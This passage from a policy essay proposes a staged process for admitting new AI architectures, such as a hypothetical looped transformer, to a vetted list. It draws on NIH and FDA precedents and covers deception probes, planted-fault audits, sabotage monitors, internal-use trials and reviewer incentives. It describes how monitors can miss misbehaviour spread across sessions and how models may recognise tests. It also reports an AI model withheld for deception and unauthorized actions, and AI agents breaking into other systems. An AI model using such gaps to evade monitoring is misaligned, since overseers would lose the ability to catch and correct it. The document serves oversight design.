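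A list of vetted designs resembles the list of certified hosts, whose history shows that a strict list can loosen within a few years. But the bacterium χ1776 stayed weak however many copies a laboratory grew, while a design that researchers can monitor at one size may become unreadable at a larger one. Bacteria also can't recognise a survival test and behave differently during it, as an AI model might. And the NIH relaxed its rules largely because the feared accidents didn't happen, whereas AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

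The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a model for handling changes to a medical device after approval. A December 2022 law lets device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. For AI software, the FDA's guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release an update only if the updated program still detects at least 95% of strokes. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make such updates without applying again. Changes outside the plan generally need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

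An entry on a list of vetted designs could include a similar plan. It might let the developer vary the loop count between two and four, or add new tasks of a tested kind, as long as specified tests still gave acceptable results. This would formalize the earlier distinction between routine changes and new methods.

The comparison with stroke detectors fails where overseers have no known correct answer to check test results against. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke, but overseers often can't establish what a model was reasoning about. A stroke detector also has one intended use, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks its developer never listed. Change plans would therefore suit adjustments within a vetted design, but not the admission of a new one.

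### A four-loop transformer

The results in this example are hypothetical. A company's vetted model has 100 layers. Its AI researchers propose a transformer with 50 layers that run four times, for 200 layers of computation per token.

**Small models.** The company trains both designs at three sizes, up to 2.4 billion parameters. The looped models keep improving up to six loops and get worse at seven, so the safety team calculates depth for six loops. At 82 operations per layer, the depth is 50 × 6 × 82 = 24,600, below the ceiling of 34,000 suggested earlier. A deception probe fitted to the last loop is 94% accurate on that loop but only 63% accurate on the second. The team fits a separate probe to each loop, which raises the lowest accuracy on any loop to 91%.

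At 20 billion parameters, an assessor plants faults in 200 copies of an ordinary model and 200 copies of a new, looped design. Auditors may do at most 10 percentage points worse on the looped design, and the whole 95% interval for the difference must lie below that limit. They diagnose 180 of the ordinary models and 164 of the looped ones. The difference is 8 points, but the interval runs from 1 to 15, so the assessor returns the design to the company. The company finds that it had penalized long reasoning while training the looped model, and removes the penalty. In a second test with new faults, the auditors diagnose 180 ordinary models and 178 looped ones. The interval is now −5 to 7, and the design passes.

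**Study model.** The company trains a looped model that does as well overall as its vetted one. The assessor has forecast that the monitor will miss 6% to 12% of covert sabotage attempts after fine-tuning. It misses 10%, compared with 9% for the vetted model. Without writing out its reasoning, the looped model can do tasks that take a person 16 minutes, compared with 12 minutes for the vetted model. The rule allows up to 18 minutes.

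**Internal use.** For three months, 200 employees use the model for work unrelated to its successors. The monitor flags 12 serious incidents in a million transcripts. Reviewers read 5,000 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find one more. That rate suggests about 200 unnoticed incidents in the million transcripts, although the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,100. The design goes back to the study stage, where the company finds that the monitor reads each session separately and overlooks misbehaviour spread across several. It fixes the monitor and repeats the trial. Reviewers now find nothing in 20,000 unflagged transcripts, which doesn't rule out 150 unnoticed incidents per million. They accept this because the vetted model passed the same check and no stricter one.

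**General use.** The design joins the list for 12 months, with limits on model size and a maximum of six loops.

Suppose admission takes 14 months, including the two setbacks. If every new architecture took that long, the company would fall about 1.5 × 14/12 = 1.75 months behind on the earlier estimate for an ordinary year, or about five months on the pessimistic one. Under a permanent ban, it would fall another 1.5 or 4.4 months behind every year. With staged admission, both the delay and the stock of withheld designs stop growing once designs begin to complete the process. This is the strongest practical argument for admitting designs at a steady pace, provided that reviewers can keep up.

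### How admission could go wrong

Developers will learn to pass any test that stays the same. The assessor should therefore plant new faults after the company has frozen the design, limit the number of attempts, and discard results from models that recognise the test too often. Approvals should also expire, perhaps after a year or when the developer wants to train a model four times as large. The earlier table of tools and design changes shows which tests to repeat. The software that links each job to a safety case could start these tests automatically and block new jobs if the results were late. Models already in general use could return to limited internal use until the tests were complete, so that a missed deadline didn't force a choice between ignoring the rule and shutting down a company's main product.

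A company that has paid for a model will press reviewers to approve it, much as it would if approval depended on test results. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, faced similar pressure in 1977 as it raced to clone the insulin gene. The team used a DNA carrier that the NIH's advisory committee had approved but the NIH had not yet certified, and later had to repeat the work with a certified one.

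Reviewers should fix the pass marks before each stage begins, and the company should keep a vetted model in development as a fallback. OpenAI showed that it could afford to reject a model when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and unauthorized actions. According to thezvi, the company hopes to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, so it may not have lost most of its investment. A fault in the architecture would be more expensive because the base model would have it too, which is another reason to hold the most demanding review before a full-scale training run.

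AI systems may also submit designs faster than people can review them. If they submit 60 a year and reviewers can take only 12 through the planted-fault stage, 48 will be waiting after the first year. No design should pass merely because a deadline has gone by. Reviewers could group designs that share a mechanism and test the most extreme member of each group, such as the one with the most loops. AI auditors could do most of the searching for faults, because their human supervisors would know which faults had been planted and could measure how often the auditors were wrong. Companies that wanted faster decisions could pay into a common fund for more reviewers, as long as they had no say in which reviewers got the work.

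Finally, the list may never grow. Reviewers are blamed for approving a bad design, but few people notice the benefits lost when they turn down a good one, so delay is the safe choice for them. The procedure should set a deadline for reviewers to either admit a design to the next stage or name the missing evidence. Refusals should also expire after about a year, because a better tool may have removed the original objection. A public body could also pay for study models of at least two excluded designs a year, chosen for how much they might improve performance, so that promising architectures aren't kept off the list only because nobody paid to test them.
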